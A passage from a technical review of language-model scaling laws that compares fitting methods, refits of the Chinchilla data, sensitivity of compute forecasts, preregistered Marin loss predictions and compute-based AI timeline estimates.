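
Unequal exponents explain little of the Llama 3 result, since α and β were nearly equal in the direct fit. Czech and colleagues simulated a sweep with those exponents and increasingly off-center runs, and found only 0.2 percent waste. The placement of Meta's actual runs therefore seems to matter more. When the researchers removed off-center runs and budgets whose curves were too flat to have a clear minimum, the two methods nearly agreed. The 6.5 percent figure still comes from comparing two fits, because nobody has trained a second model of that size to test the other split.

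Their remedy is a simpler way to do the direct fit. Once α and β are fixed, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares finds the best values of those three constants exactly. This technique, called variable projection, reduces the search from five constants to the two exponents. A grid of 1,024 starting points then allows 32 values for each exponent, compared with four values per constant in a five-way search. The two-way search is also much more reliable. In the five-way search, the fit is far more sensitive to the exponents than to A or B, and this imbalance can make the search stop early.

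Czech and colleagues added noise to artificial data with very unequal exponents and increasingly off-center runs, then fitted the data 9,216 times with each method.

| Method | Largest error in the growth exponent for N |
|---|---|
| Parabolas | 716% |
| Direct fit from one random starting point | 296% |
| Direct fit as in the Chinchilla paper | 44% |
| Variable projection | 34% |

These are worst cases, and most of the noise was stronger than in real sweeps. Variable projection and the careful version of the direct fit had about the same typical accuracy, so using a direct fit matters more than which one. In a separate test with equal exponents, well-centered runs and realistic noise, the estimates from parabolas still had about eight times the variance. All these tests assume the Chinchilla formula is correct.

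### Choosing a formula

Kaplan and colleagues had used a different formula:

L = [(N_c/N)^(α/β) + D_c/D]^β

Here N_c and D_c are constants. The formula reduces to (N_c/N)^α with unlimited data and to (D_c/D)^β with an unlimited model, so α and β are still the exponents for model size and data. The formula has no floor. Kaplan and colleagues chose it so that, with plentiful data, the loss of a given model approaches its limit in whole powers of 1/D. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that Hutter's theory, among others, would lead us to expect fractional powers instead.

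In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model, whereas in Chinchilla's sum, doubling the data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Skaling*, using the Farseer runs. They found that the benefit of more data changed with model size across the whole range, contrary to Chinchilla's sum, and that for the most part increasing N and D together lowered the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects.

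They proposed a formula with one additional constant, k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k = 1, the formula reduces to Chinchilla's sum. Any other value makes the effects of N and D depend on each other. They fitted both formulas to the Farseer runs and to SK-Grid, their own sweep of 134 runs, then predicted the loss of runs they had left out of the fits. The table gives the average error of these predictions.

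| Runs predicted | Farseer, sum | Farseer, Skaling | SK-Grid, sum | SK-Grid, Skaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the fitted range | 0.77% | 0.41% | 0.81% | 0.33% |
| Larger models | 1.48% | 0.47% | 0.83% | 0.39% |
| More data | 1.98% | 0.88% | 1.44% | 0.58% |
| Larger models and more data | 2.46% | 2.31% | 5.17% | 0.70% |

Skaling did better throughout, but the last row is based on only seven Farseer runs and three SK-Grid runs, and Skaling's advantage on those Farseer runs is slight. The nine-constant Farseer formula usually did worse than Skaling despite its greater flexibility, possibly because it is harder to fit.

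Videau and colleagues also tried fitting only the runs that used the least compute, which were small models trained on many different amounts of data and models of many sizes trained on little data. These runs took about a tenth of the compute on Farseer and a fifth on SK-Grid. For the hardest predictions, Skaling's error was 1.5 percent on Farseer and 1.2 percent on SK-Grid, compared with 9.8 and 14.6 percent for the sum. A sum can therefore fit very well within the measured range and still extrapolate badly from unbalanced runs.

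The two formulas also give quite different exponents. In Skaling, the reducible loss on the compute-optimal path falls with exponent γ = kαβ/(α+β), so its α and β can't be compared directly with Chinchilla's. On SK-Grid, Chinchilla's formula gives γ = 0.16 with a floor of 1.75, while Skaling gives γ = 0.10 with a floor of 1.14. Halving the reducible loss takes about 70 times the compute under Chinchilla's formula and about 740 times under Skaling, although Skaling's lower floor also means there is more loss to remove.

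None of the runs is large enough to determine which floor is right. A value of k below 1 makes the reducible loss fall more slowly at large scale, which looks much like approaching a higher floor. On Farseer, Skaling's floor is almost zero, but Videau and colleagues don't take this to mean that the loss can fall that far.

Skaling's advantage also depends on the sweep. On the original Chinchilla runs and a set of Farseer models trained on code, k was between 0.77 and 0.90, and the two formulas were about equally accurate.

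Another option is to do without a formula for the whole surface. Barkeshli and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the loss from N and D. On held-out Chinchilla runs, its mean squared error was almost half that of the sum. They also fitted a separate curve to the runs at each model size:

L = E_N + B_N/D^(β_N)

These one-dimensional fits had about one-sixth the error of the sum. Their lower error is partly due to having many more constants, but it also suggests that β varies with model size. Apart from some outliers, β ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, whereas the sum gives a single β of 0.37 for the same data.

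The neural network has no exponents to inspect, so Barkeshli and colleagues used it to find the lowest loss at each compute budget and fitted a power law with a floor to those losses. This gave γ = 0.16, close to the 0.178 from the sum formula, so a formula that fits less well can still give a similar compute exponent. They had to cut off the ends of the compute range by hand, because the network was less accurate there and the best N or D sometimes lay outside the range they had sampled.

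A single curve in compute may be enough for forecasting at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. Videau and colleagues fitted one at each of 14 ratios to the Farseer runs that used less compute, and predicted the runs that used the most with an average error of 0.99 percent. Skaling, fitted once to all the ratios, had an error of 0.60 percent, and the sum had an error of 2.34 percent. But curves fitted separately to each ratio can't show which ratio is best.

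Whatever the formula, a close fit doesn't guarantee a good forecast. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted Chinchilla's sum with two search algorithms and tested it on runs with up to 1,024 times the compute. With either algorithm, the error on the new runs was roughly ten times the error on the fitted ones.

### Choosing the runs

For *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024), Choshen, Zhang and Andreas collected the losses of 485 published models from more than 40 families. They fitted over 1,000 scaling laws to the smaller models in these families and used them to predict the losses of the largest models.

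Some error is unavoidable, because retraining the same model with a different random seed (which sets its initial parameters, for example) can change its loss by up to about 4 percent. Choshen and colleagues treat 4 percent as the best accuracy usually achievable. Videau and colleagues predicted loss much more accurately, but their runs shared one carefully tuned recipe. An error of 4 percent is often acceptable when choosing between designs, but it is a serious problem when estimating an exponent, because 4 percent of Chinchilla's total loss is a third of its reducible loss.

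Training every model several times would reduce the noise, but it takes a lot of compute. Choshen and colleagues recommend using that compute to train more models of different sizes, with five as a safe minimum. Models close in size to the target generally give better predictions, but a single unlucky large run can make the forecast worse. Choshen and colleagues sometimes predicted the performance of models far larger than those in the fit with reasonable accuracy, including a Pythia model 34 times as large.

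They also recommend using losses recorded throughout training. Fits that used only the end of each run were usually less accurate. They advise leaving out the first 10 billion tokens, when the loss is erratic. For Pythia and Meta's OPT models, this cut the error from over 15 percent to between 4 and 10 percent.

This advice conflicts with Hoffmann and colleagues' warning about losses recorded partway through a learning-rate schedule. Choshen and colleagues concede that their approach is unprincipled but defend it because it predicts well. In their own experiments, Li and colleagues found that losses from the middle of training sometimes made a fit more stable, but not reliably. Final losses from schedules that match the length of each run are safer for estimating exponents, if the compute budget allows enough runs.

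When the budget allows for only one model in a new family, researchers can borrow A and α from another family. Choshen and colleagues used borrowed values and the training curves of models with 1 billion parameters to predict the loss of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to within 1 percent. The same approach failed for the largest OPT model, which has 175 billion parameters. The error was 37 percent when they extrapolated from a model with 8.7 billion parameters and 15 percent when they extrapolated from one with 30 billion.

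A sweep can predict the next model well and still leave α and β uncertain. Across the families, A and α rose and fell together, as did B and β, so the fitted A or B can compensate for an error in its exponent. Three combinations of the five constants accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation between families.

The range of runs can also bias the estimated optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. Li and colleagues trained models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters and refitted the formula to different subsets. Fitting only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter put the optimum below 18 for budgets above 10^22 FLOP, while fitting only runs with at least 22 put it above 22. A sweep should therefore include ratios well above and below the expected optimum. Leaving out all models above about 100 million parameters also shifted the predicted ratio considerably, as did using one learning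 rate for every model size.

The starting point of the search can also affect the fitted constants. When Li and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla runs starting from Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants, they got almost the same constants back, although a search from many starting points found a better fit. A refit that starts from published values may therefore appear to confirm them even when a better fit exists.

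Many papers omit details that readers need to check for such problems. Of the 51 papers in the survey, 28 described how they fitted the curve and 19 provided analysis code. Only 13 involved training a model with more than 2 billion parameters. Li and colleagues propose a checklist for future papers that covers the formula, the training settings, the choice of checkpoints, and the error measure and starting points of the fit.

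## How far the implied rates move when the same data are refitted

Several groups have refitted the same Chinchilla runs, and their results show how much the implied rate of progress depends on the fit. The refits predict similar losses for models inside the measured range but give very different estimates of how much compute it would take to improve far beyond it.

### Recovering the Chinchilla data

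Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original table of losses, so they recovered 245 of the 400-odd runs from a scatter plot in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper. Each point is one run. Its position gives the run's compute and model size, and its color gives the loss. The PDF stores the plot as shapes with exact coordinates, so they converted it to a text format and read off each point's position and color. The color scale has 256 steps, which limits the accuracy of each loss to about 0.01.

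The refit excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter. For unknown reasons, some of the larger models in that group had losses up to 70 percent above those of runs with similar compute. The refit used the same formula and error measure as Hoffmann and colleagues.

| Constant | Original fit | Refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) |
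| Parameter exponent α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| Data exponent β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |

The parameter term hardly changed, but the floor and the data exponent rose. The original floor is about four standard errors below the new one.

One of the two faults in the published constants was rounding. The paper gives β as 0.28, while comments in its source files give 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, the rounded value makes the data term 13 percent too large. Restoring the missing digits closed most, but not all, of the gap in accuracy between the two fits.

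The other fault was in the search for the best constants. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the error over their runs instead of adding it up. The averaged values were so small that the search program stopped before it reached the minimum, as they later confirmed.

The early stopping also explains why Hoffmann and colleagues reported such narrow confidence intervals. Researchers often estimate uncertainty by resampling their runs at random many times and repeating the fit on each sample. In this case, each repeat stopped close to where it had started, so the estimates barely differed. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent at which the optimal model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues got an interval about 50 times as wide, and calculated that the original precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

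*Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf* (2024), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, extracted the points again and found that the model sizes in the recovered data were off by about 10 percent because of a misplaced axis label. Correcting the sizes left β at 0.37 and lowered α to 0.33 and the floor to 1.80 in the post's resampled estimates, all within the standard errors of the refit. Barkeshli and colleagues also refitted the recovered data and got nearly the same five constants as Besiroglu and colleagues.

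### A higher exponent and slower progress

Above about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, well inside the range of the sweep, the total loss falls more slowly under the refit than under Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit. Starting from Chinchilla's budget, ten times the compute would lower the loss by 0.053 nats under the refit, compared with 0.067 under the original. The refit raises γ from 0.154 to 0.178, which cuts the halving factor from about 90 to 49 and would by itself make scaling more effective. For large models, this is outweighed by the refit's higher floor, which leaves less loss for added compute to remove.

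Putting the optimal N and D into each full set of constants, with the original ones unrounded, gives the loss on the compute-optimal path:

original fit: L = 1.693 + 814 × (C/6)^−0.1548

refit: L = 1.817 + 1,968 × (C/6)^−0.1783

Solving each equation for C gives the compute needed to reach a particular loss.

| Target loss | Original fit (FLOP) | Refit (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.40 | 3.6 × 10^20 | 3.7 × 10^20 | 1.04 |
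| 2.20 | 3.1 × 10^21 | 3.9 × 10^21 | 1.3 |
| 2.00 | 7.8 × 10^22 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 3.2 |
| 1.90 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 |
| 1.85 | 6.0 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^27 | about 630 |
| 1.80 | 7.2 × 10^25 | never | – |

At a loss of 2.40, the two fits require about the same compute. At 1.90, the refit requires 21 times as much as the original, or a little over two more years if compute grows fourfold a year. Under the refit, no amount of compute is enough to reach a loss between 1.69 and 1.82, though the original fit allows it. A loss of 1.80, for example, would take about twice the compute that Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model under the original fit.

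The refit also lowers the data term's share of Chinchilla's reducible loss from 63 percent to 48 percent, so a shortage of text matters less relative to a shortage of parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues list work that relied on the old values and warn that many of these results may need revision. The list includes a popular blog post, *chinchilla's wild implications*, which used the values to suggest that developers might be running out of data. Epoch AI, the research organization where Besiroglu and colleagues worked, had also used the old values to put an upper limit on the compute needed for models that could replace human researchers.

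### Other fits to the same runs

The refit also depends on which runs are included. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five excluded runs back in, β rose to 0.45 and the floor to 1.89. That fit determined B very poorly, with a standard error about five times the estimate.

Czech and colleagues fitted the 217 recovered runs that used less than 10^21 FLOP, changing only the measure of error between fits. Minimizing squared errors gave a floor of 1.91, while a Huber loss gave 1.83. The table shows what each set of constants implies on the compute-optimal path.

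| Fit | Floor | γ | Halving factor | Loss at 10^21 FLOP | FLOP needed for a loss of 1.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.155 | 88 | 2.30 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 240 runs | 1.82 | 0.178 | 49 | 2.31 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| Czech and colleagues, Huber loss | 1.83 | 0.181 | 46 | 2.30 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, all 245 runs | 1.89 | 0.196 | 35 | 2.31 | about 2 × 10^25 |
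| Czech and colleagues, squared errors | 1.91 | 0.199 | 33 | 2.31 | 6.5 × 10^25 |

All five fits give almost the same loss at 10^21 FLOP, but the estimated compute needed to reach a loss of 1.95 varies by a factor of about 260. Changing the error measure while keeping the same 217 runs and formula changes this estimate by a factor of 36.

The floor and γ rise together down the table. Every curve has to pass through roughly the same measured losses, so a higher floor leaves less reducible loss, which must then shrink by a larger proportion to match the data. Zhao and Ren describe the same coupling between the floor, the slope and the constant in front of the power law. Comparing exponents alone is therefore misleading. The fit with the highest γ, and so the fastest apparent progress, requires the most compute to reach a loss of 1.95.

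Researchers disagree on which error measure is best. Czech and colleagues defend squared errors on the grounds that the noise in six real sweeps showed no strong sign of changing with the compute budget. Mlodozeniec and Frei report anecdotally that measuring errors in the logarithm of the loss, as Hoffmann and colleagues did, gives better forecasts.

### Errors in counting parameters

Errors in the model sizes can also distort a fit. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the parameter counts published for the Chinchilla models didn't match a standard calculation from the models' dimensions. The two counts differed for all 50 models, by 7 percent on average and 15 percent at most. Swapping one set for the other barely changed the fit, so they deliberately introduced four kinds of error and refitted the formula each time.

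Multiplying every count by the same number c leaves the exponent intact. Since

A/N^α = (A × c^α)/(cN)^α

the fit only has to change A to compensate. This worked for most multipliers between 0.001 and 1,000, and failed only for the two smallest. The recommended number of tokens per parameter shifts, but it remains about the same at every budget.

Adding a fixed number to every parameter count changes the exponent. An extra 40 million parameters almost doubles the smallest Chinchilla model, which has 42 million, but makes little difference to one with 16 billion. This shrinks the ratio between the largest and smallest sizes while leaving the losses unchanged, so the fitted curve has to be steeper. As the adjustment went from subtracting about 40 million to adding about 40 million, α rose from 0.20 to 0.48 and the floor from 1.57 to 1.90. With β at 0.37, the halving factor would fall from about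 220 to 28.

Errors that grow or shrink systematically with model size also distort α. Schaeffer and colleagues stretched or compressed the sizes around their geometric mean μ:

recorded N = μ × (N/μ)^s

This divides α by s. If s is 1.1, two models that really differ 100-fold in size appear to differ 158-fold, and α falls from about 0.35 to 0.32. The halving factor then rises from 49 to about 60.

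Random errors in the counts mostly made the constants less certain and lowered α slightly. With very large random errors, the fit could hardly determine α. The data exponent β showed no trend under any of the three systematic errors, because the token counts were still correct.

Adding a fixed number to the parameter counts resembles including the parameters tied to the vocabulary, which Kaplan and colleagues left out. Schaeffer and colleagues report that including them raised α from 0.135 to 0.366 in Pearce and Song's analysis. The number of vocabulary parameters grows with a model's width, so a fixed addition is only an approximation.

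### Equally good fits with different forecasts

Resampling shows how a fit might change if the runs had been different. Mlodozeniec and Frei instead asked what else would fit the existing runs. When many fits are almost equally good but give different forecasts, they call this a Rashomon effect, a term from the statistician Leo Breiman.

One analysis used four real sweeps: 123 of the Chinchilla runs, 133 runs from the Llama 3 paper, 81 from Delphi and 149 from a study of models with up to 17 billion parameters. For each sweep, it ran the standard Chinchilla-style fit from 3,125 starting points and recorded the fit's error. It then searched for other sets of constants with no larger error, and selected those that predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the largest training budget, with 20 tokens per parameter.

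The compute needed to reach the same target loss differed between the two extreme fits by a factor of 14 in one sweep and up to 146 in another. If compute grew fourfold a year, a 14-fold increase would take about two years and a 146-fold increase about three and a half.

The true ranges could be wider, because the search for extreme fits may have missed some. But the standard fit was not the best possible, so some alternatives qualified only because they were compared with a weaker fit. The ranges generally narrowed when the standard fit used more starting points. A better search for the standard fit would therefore remove part of the spread, though these experiments don't show how much.

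To separate poor searching from real ambiguity, Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a search that can prove how close a fit is to the best one:

1. Rewrite the formula so that raising any of its constants raises every predicted loss in the sweep, or at least leaves it unchanged. This requires replacing α with e^−α, for example, since a larger α lowers the prediction.
2. Choose a range for each constant. Together, these ranges form a "box" of possible fits. Setting all the constants to their lowest values gives the lowest loss that any fit in the box can predict for a run, and setting them all to their highest values gives the highest.
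3. If the measured loss of a run lies outside these limits, every fit in the box must miss it by at least that distance. Averaging the penalties for these misses over all runs gives a minimum error for the whole box.
4. Discard the box if its minimum error is worse than that of the best fit found so far. Otherwise split it in two and repeat.
5. Stop when no remaining box could improve on the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance.

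A variant of the search puts limits on forecasts by looking for the highest or lowest loss that any near-best fit predicts at a larger budget. The computation needed can grow exponentially with the number of constants. For a curve with three constants, L = E + K/C^γ, each limit took less than a minute to compute. For the five-constant Chinchilla formula, proving limits at the required precision required too much computation, so the 14- and 146-fold figures come from an ordinary search.

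Mlodozeniec and Frei generated ten artificial losses at budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP, with 2 percent noise. Two fits of the three-constant curve had errors within 0.12 percent of each other, and the search proved that the better fit's error was within 0.02 percent of the best possible. Yet at 300 times the largest budget, the two fits' estimates of the compute needed for the same loss differed by a factor of 74.6. Among fits with errors within 1 percent of the best, the predicted loss at that budget ranged from 0.12 to 0.24.

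This example is ambiguous by design. Its true curve joins two power laws, with exponents of 0.47 and 0.33, and the fitted formula cannot reproduce that curve. The example therefore proves that a nearly perfect search can leave a forecast undetermined, but not that this is common. The real sweeps suggest that this may be common, although without the same guarantee. Neither result accounts for the randomness of training, since each data point is a single run.

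### Robust and fragile quantities

When a curve is nearly flat, a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, lowering the loss by 1 percent from its level at Chinchilla's budget takes about twice the compute. At 100 times that budget, the same reduction takes six times the compute. This is why a fit can predict loss well but give a poor estimate of the compute needed to reach a given loss. The Delphi team, for example, predicted the loss of its largest model to within 0.2 percent, even though Delphi is one of the sweeps whose fits differ widely.

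Loss predictions inside the measured range are robust. When Videau and colleagues fitted the standard formula to part of the Chinchilla data, it predicted the losses of held-out runs within the fitted range with an average error of 0.63 percent, and those of larger models with an error of 1.16 percent.

Chinchilla's split between parameters and data holds up fairly well as a practical guide, although refitting changes the estimated optimum. The optimal model size grows with compute C as C^0.45 in the original fit, C^0.51 in the refit and C^0.57 in Czech and colleagues' fit with squared errors. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the optimal ratios are about 59, 18 and 6 tokens per parameter, respectively. But the loss changes little near the optimum, so Chinchilla's actual ratio of 20 would waste only about 9 percent of the compute if the original fit were right, almost none if the refit were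 right and about 13 percent if Czech and colleagues' fit were right.

The fitting method can still lead to a split between parameters and training tokens that wastes compute. On the Chinchilla data, Czech and colleagues found that fitting parabolas instead of the full formula would waste 38 percent of the compute at about Chinchilla's budget, or 12.5 percent after they removed unsuitable runs. The best split also becomes more uncertain with scale. From 10^26 FLOP upward, Besiroglu and colleagues' refit is consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

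The estimated floor depends heavily on the fit, and so does any estimate of the compute needed to get close to it. Refitting the same data raised the floor from 1.69 to 1.91. At 10^21 FLOP, the fits with the lowest and highest floors predict losses that differ by less than 0.02 nats, which is not much more than the accuracy of the recovered losses. The difference grows to 0.10 nats at Chinchilla's budget and 0.15 at 10^26 FLOP. A few larger runs with the same text and training recipe would therefore do more to determine the floor than another refit of the small ones.

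## Forecasts made from fitted curves and how they turned out

Forecasting a large run's result before it finishes is a better test of a scaling law than another refit, because nobody can adjust the constants afterward. Forecasts of loss have done well, even for runs that used hundreds of times more compute than those in the fit. Forecasts of costs, benchmark scores or dates depend much more on assumptions that nobody can check against the training runs.

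### Forecasting the loss of a single run

The best-known early case is GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a power law with a floor, L = E + K/C^γ, to smaller models trained by the same methods with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using partial results, and measured the loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The final loss was very close to the curve. But OpenAI published only a chart, without the constants or the size of the error, and disclosed the forecast only after it had succeeded.

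The Marin project publishes its forecasts in advance. Its forecast for the largest Delphi model came within 0.2 percent of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run. Using one recipe for every Delphi model helped. According to Marin, the recipe turns a compute budget into a complete set of training settings, and scales the learning rate in proportion to the number of training tokens raised to the power −0.3. The largest run therefore required no new choices that could have disturbed the trend from the smaller runs.

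Marin then tried mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks and a router sends each token to only a few of them, so most of the parameters are idle at any moment. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives a predicted loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active per token. The actual loss was slightly lower, and *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) puts the error at under 1 percent. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that a second model, with 67 billion parameters and 2 billion active, also finished within 1 percent of its target.

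These successes partly reflect caution. Dial explains that the team wanted to show it could train large models predictably, and that the evidence that its earlier designs were stable would not have applied to a very different one. The team also spent about a month before its next launch looking for faults. In one test, raising the learning rate for the token vectors by 20 percent increased the largest spike in their gradient from about 6 times the median to about 60 times. In another, leaving out a term that restrains the output scores made the loss blow up in long runs. A scaling law can't predict failures like these, so its forecasts apply only to runs that avoid them.

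The next launch was a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, trained on 18 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, with active parameters as N, that is about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The registered forecast, for the model's score on a text-prediction benchmark called Paloma, came from runs 300 times smaller. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes it as a lower bound on performance, since the team planned to keep improving the model during the run. Dial reports two changes to the data mix during training, which ended on November 5, 2026. A score worse than forecast would therefore count against the scaling law, but a better one could come from the improvements made during the run.

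### What an error of 0.2 percent means in compute

A forecast that misses the loss by a small fraction ε misses the compute by a larger one, roughly

ε × L / [γ(L − E)]

The two main Chinchilla fits show the size of this effect at Delphi's largest budget, 10^23 FLOP. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives a loss of 2.03 nats, of which 0.21 is reducible. A 0.2 percent error in the loss is 0.004 nats, or about 2 percent of the reducible loss, and is equivalent to 11 percent of the compute (9 percent under the original fit). A 1 percent error, the limit reported for the mixture-of-experts runs, is equivalent to a factor of 1.5 to 1.75 in compute.

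A forecast with a 1 percent error is accurate enough to confirm compute savings as large as those of the 129-billion-parameter model. According to Hall, that model needed 6.7 times less compute in theory than the Delphi recipe would have, and 3.6 times less in practice on the chips used. The same error is too large to reliably confirm that a new method saves 20 percent.

Delphi's accuracy is surprising. For each of four sweeps, including Delphi's, curves that fit almost equally well differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for a given loss at the same 300-fold distance. On the refitted Chinchilla curve at 10^23 FLOP, factors of 14 and 146 correspond to about 4 and 6 percent of the loss. Delphi's error was at most a twentieth of that.

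The two results are compatible. Mlodozeniec and Frei searched for the most extreme fits that the data allowed, whereas a forecaster uses only the best fit, which may be much closer to the truth. But because the data also allowed the extreme fits, the small runs alone did not guarantee Delphi's success. One accurate forecast is also only weak evidence that the next will be accurate.

The original Chinchilla fit and the refit already differ by 0.043 nats, or about 2 percent, at 10^23 FLOP, so a finished large run helps to choose between them. The largest runs in a fit matter most for the same reason. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, which fits curves to a later stage of training, lets readers remove the largest runs and see the forecasts for 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP get worse. It also finds that a curve without a loss floor predicts a loss that is too low at large budgets.

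### Curves that bend

All these forecasts assume that the exponent stays the same beyond the measured range. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), by Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, drops that assumption and joins several power laws smoothly. With one break, the formula for a resource x is

L = E + b x^(−p) × [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−qf)

The exponent is p when x is much smaller than d, because the bracket is then close to 1, and p + q when x is much larger than d. The constant f determines how gradual the change is, and small values give a sharp bend. The curve becomes flatter after the break if q is negative and steeper if q is positive. Each further break multiplies the formula by another bracket and adds three constants.

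Caballero and colleagues found that this formula extrapolated more accurately than simpler ones on a large collection of vision and language tasks. It can also describe curves that a single power law can't, such as those where the error rises for a while before falling again, or those for arithmetic tasks where models barely improve at first and then improve suddenly.

But the formula can predict a bend only if the data already contain some trace of it. Suppose the exponent is 0.15 before the break and 0.10 after it, f is 0.25, and the largest run in the sweep uses a tenth of the compute at the break. The break then changes that run's reducible loss by about one part in a million, far less than the random variation between runs. At 100 times the compute of the break, the reducible loss is 26 percent higher than the straight line predicts, and reaching the predicted loss takes ten times as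 much compute.

With a gentler bend (f = 1), the same run's reducible loss would be about 0.5 percent above the line. If a tenth of the total loss is reducible, the gap is 0.05 percent of the total. Researchers might detect this in an extremely clean sweep, but they could easily mistake it for a slightly higher floor. Adding breaks to the formula doesn't solve the problem, because more constants give it more ways to match the same data and then diverge.

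The GPT-4 and Delphi forecasts show that those models' loss curves had no large unexpected bend over the ranges the forecasts covered. This doesn't establish that the curves will stay as smooth over the next few hundredfold increases in scale, particularly if developers change the data or run short of it.

### Projections for benchmarks and their costs

Some earlier forecasts extended further ahead and used benchmark error rates instead of the loss. In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) calculated from the Baidu learning curves that reaching targets set by experts in five applications would require datasets 33 to 971 times larger and models 6.6 to 456 times larger.

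For images, the target was to cut the error on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 19.4 to 5 percent. On a curve with the measured data exponent of 0.309 and no lower limit on error, this 3.9-fold cut takes 3.9^(1/0.309), or about 81, times the data.

Datasets soon grew to the sizes in the forecast. A common dataset for language models in the 2010s had about a billion words. Even the largest multiple in the forecast, 971, would bring that to about a trillion, and Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022. By then, however, transformers had replaced the networks that Hestness and colleagues studied, so Chinchilla shows that training on this much data was feasible but doesn't test the predicted accuracies.

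*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), by Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, collected results from about a thousand papers on image recognition, translation and other tasks, and plotted each system's performance against the compute used to train it. In a 2021 article, *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, they reported that compute had grown with at least the ninth power of the improvement in performance. Halving the error would therefore take about 500 (2^9) times as much compute. They projected that a system with a 5 percent error on ImageNet, which past gains suggested might arrive by 2025, would cost about $100 billion to train.

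Nobody is known to have spent anywhere near that much on an image classifier. The best error rate was about 11.5 percent in 2020, and Google's CoCa model reached 9.0 percent in 2022, still well above 5 percent. CoCa trained for about five days on 2,048 of Google's chips, which would have cost roughly a million dollars at rental prices.

Both projections estimated the cost of reaching 5 percent error, but that target may have been lower than even a perfect classifier would score. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 6 percent of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong. A perfect classifier would disagree with most of those labels, so its measured error would be around 6 percent.

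The line that Thompson and colleagues fitted also combines different methods. Newer systems usually have both more compute and better designs, so the line mixes the two effects, and its slope could differ greatly from the slope for a single method. The dollar figure also depends on future computing prices and on how much compute future methods need. Epoch AI cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 100-fold in five years. If the fitted line included none of that gain, five years of it alone would reduce a $100 billion cost to $1 billion.

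### From loss to text that a judge can't identify

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, tried to go from the loss to a date for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. They called the method the Direct Approach. Its central assumption is that a model is at least as competent as human experts if nobody can distinguish its work from theirs. The argument has six steps:

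1. The cross-entropy loss is the entropy of the text, meaning its inherent unpredictability, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. If the floor E is the entropy, the reducible loss L − E is the divergence. It is also the average evidence per token, in nats, that an ideal judge gets about whether a human or the model wrote a text.
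2. Suppose the judge starts with even odds and stops at 90 percent confidence, or odds of nine to one. That takes ln 9, or 2.2 nats, of net evidence in one direction. The judge is right nine times out of ten, so the average evidence for the truth at that point is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2 = 1.76 nats. The judge therefore needs about 1.76/(L − E) tokens.
3. Human judges miss much of the evidence. If they need s times as much text, where s is the slowdown factor, the required length is k = 1.76s/(L − E).
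4. Choose a task and set k to its length. Barnett and Besiroglu chose writing scientific papers, because they thought software was most likely to transform society by automating science.
5. Solve for the reducible loss and use the Chinchilla formula to find the compute that reaches it.
6. Estimate when developers will have that much effective compute.

For Chinchilla, whose reducible loss is 0.23 nats, an ideal judge would need only about 8 tokens. Epoch AI's median guess for s is 53, so a human judge would need about 400. Epoch estimates that an average scientific paper is 5,600 tokens long. For a human judge to need that much text, the reducible loss would have to fall to 1.76 × 53/5,600, or 0.017 nats. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit, reaching that loss would take about 10^31 FLOP, some 20 million times the compute used to train Chinchilla.

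Barnett and Besiroglu treat the result as an upper bound because competence doesn't require imitation. A program can play Go extremely well without playing like a human, and there may be ways to automate science that take less compute than copying scientists' text. Epoch AI therefore shifts its distribution lower by multiplying each value's logarithmic distance from 10^25 FLOP by five-sevenths, so a bound of 10^32 becomes 10^30. It also lowers the probability of values near or below 10^25, since training runs of that size had not produced transformative AI.

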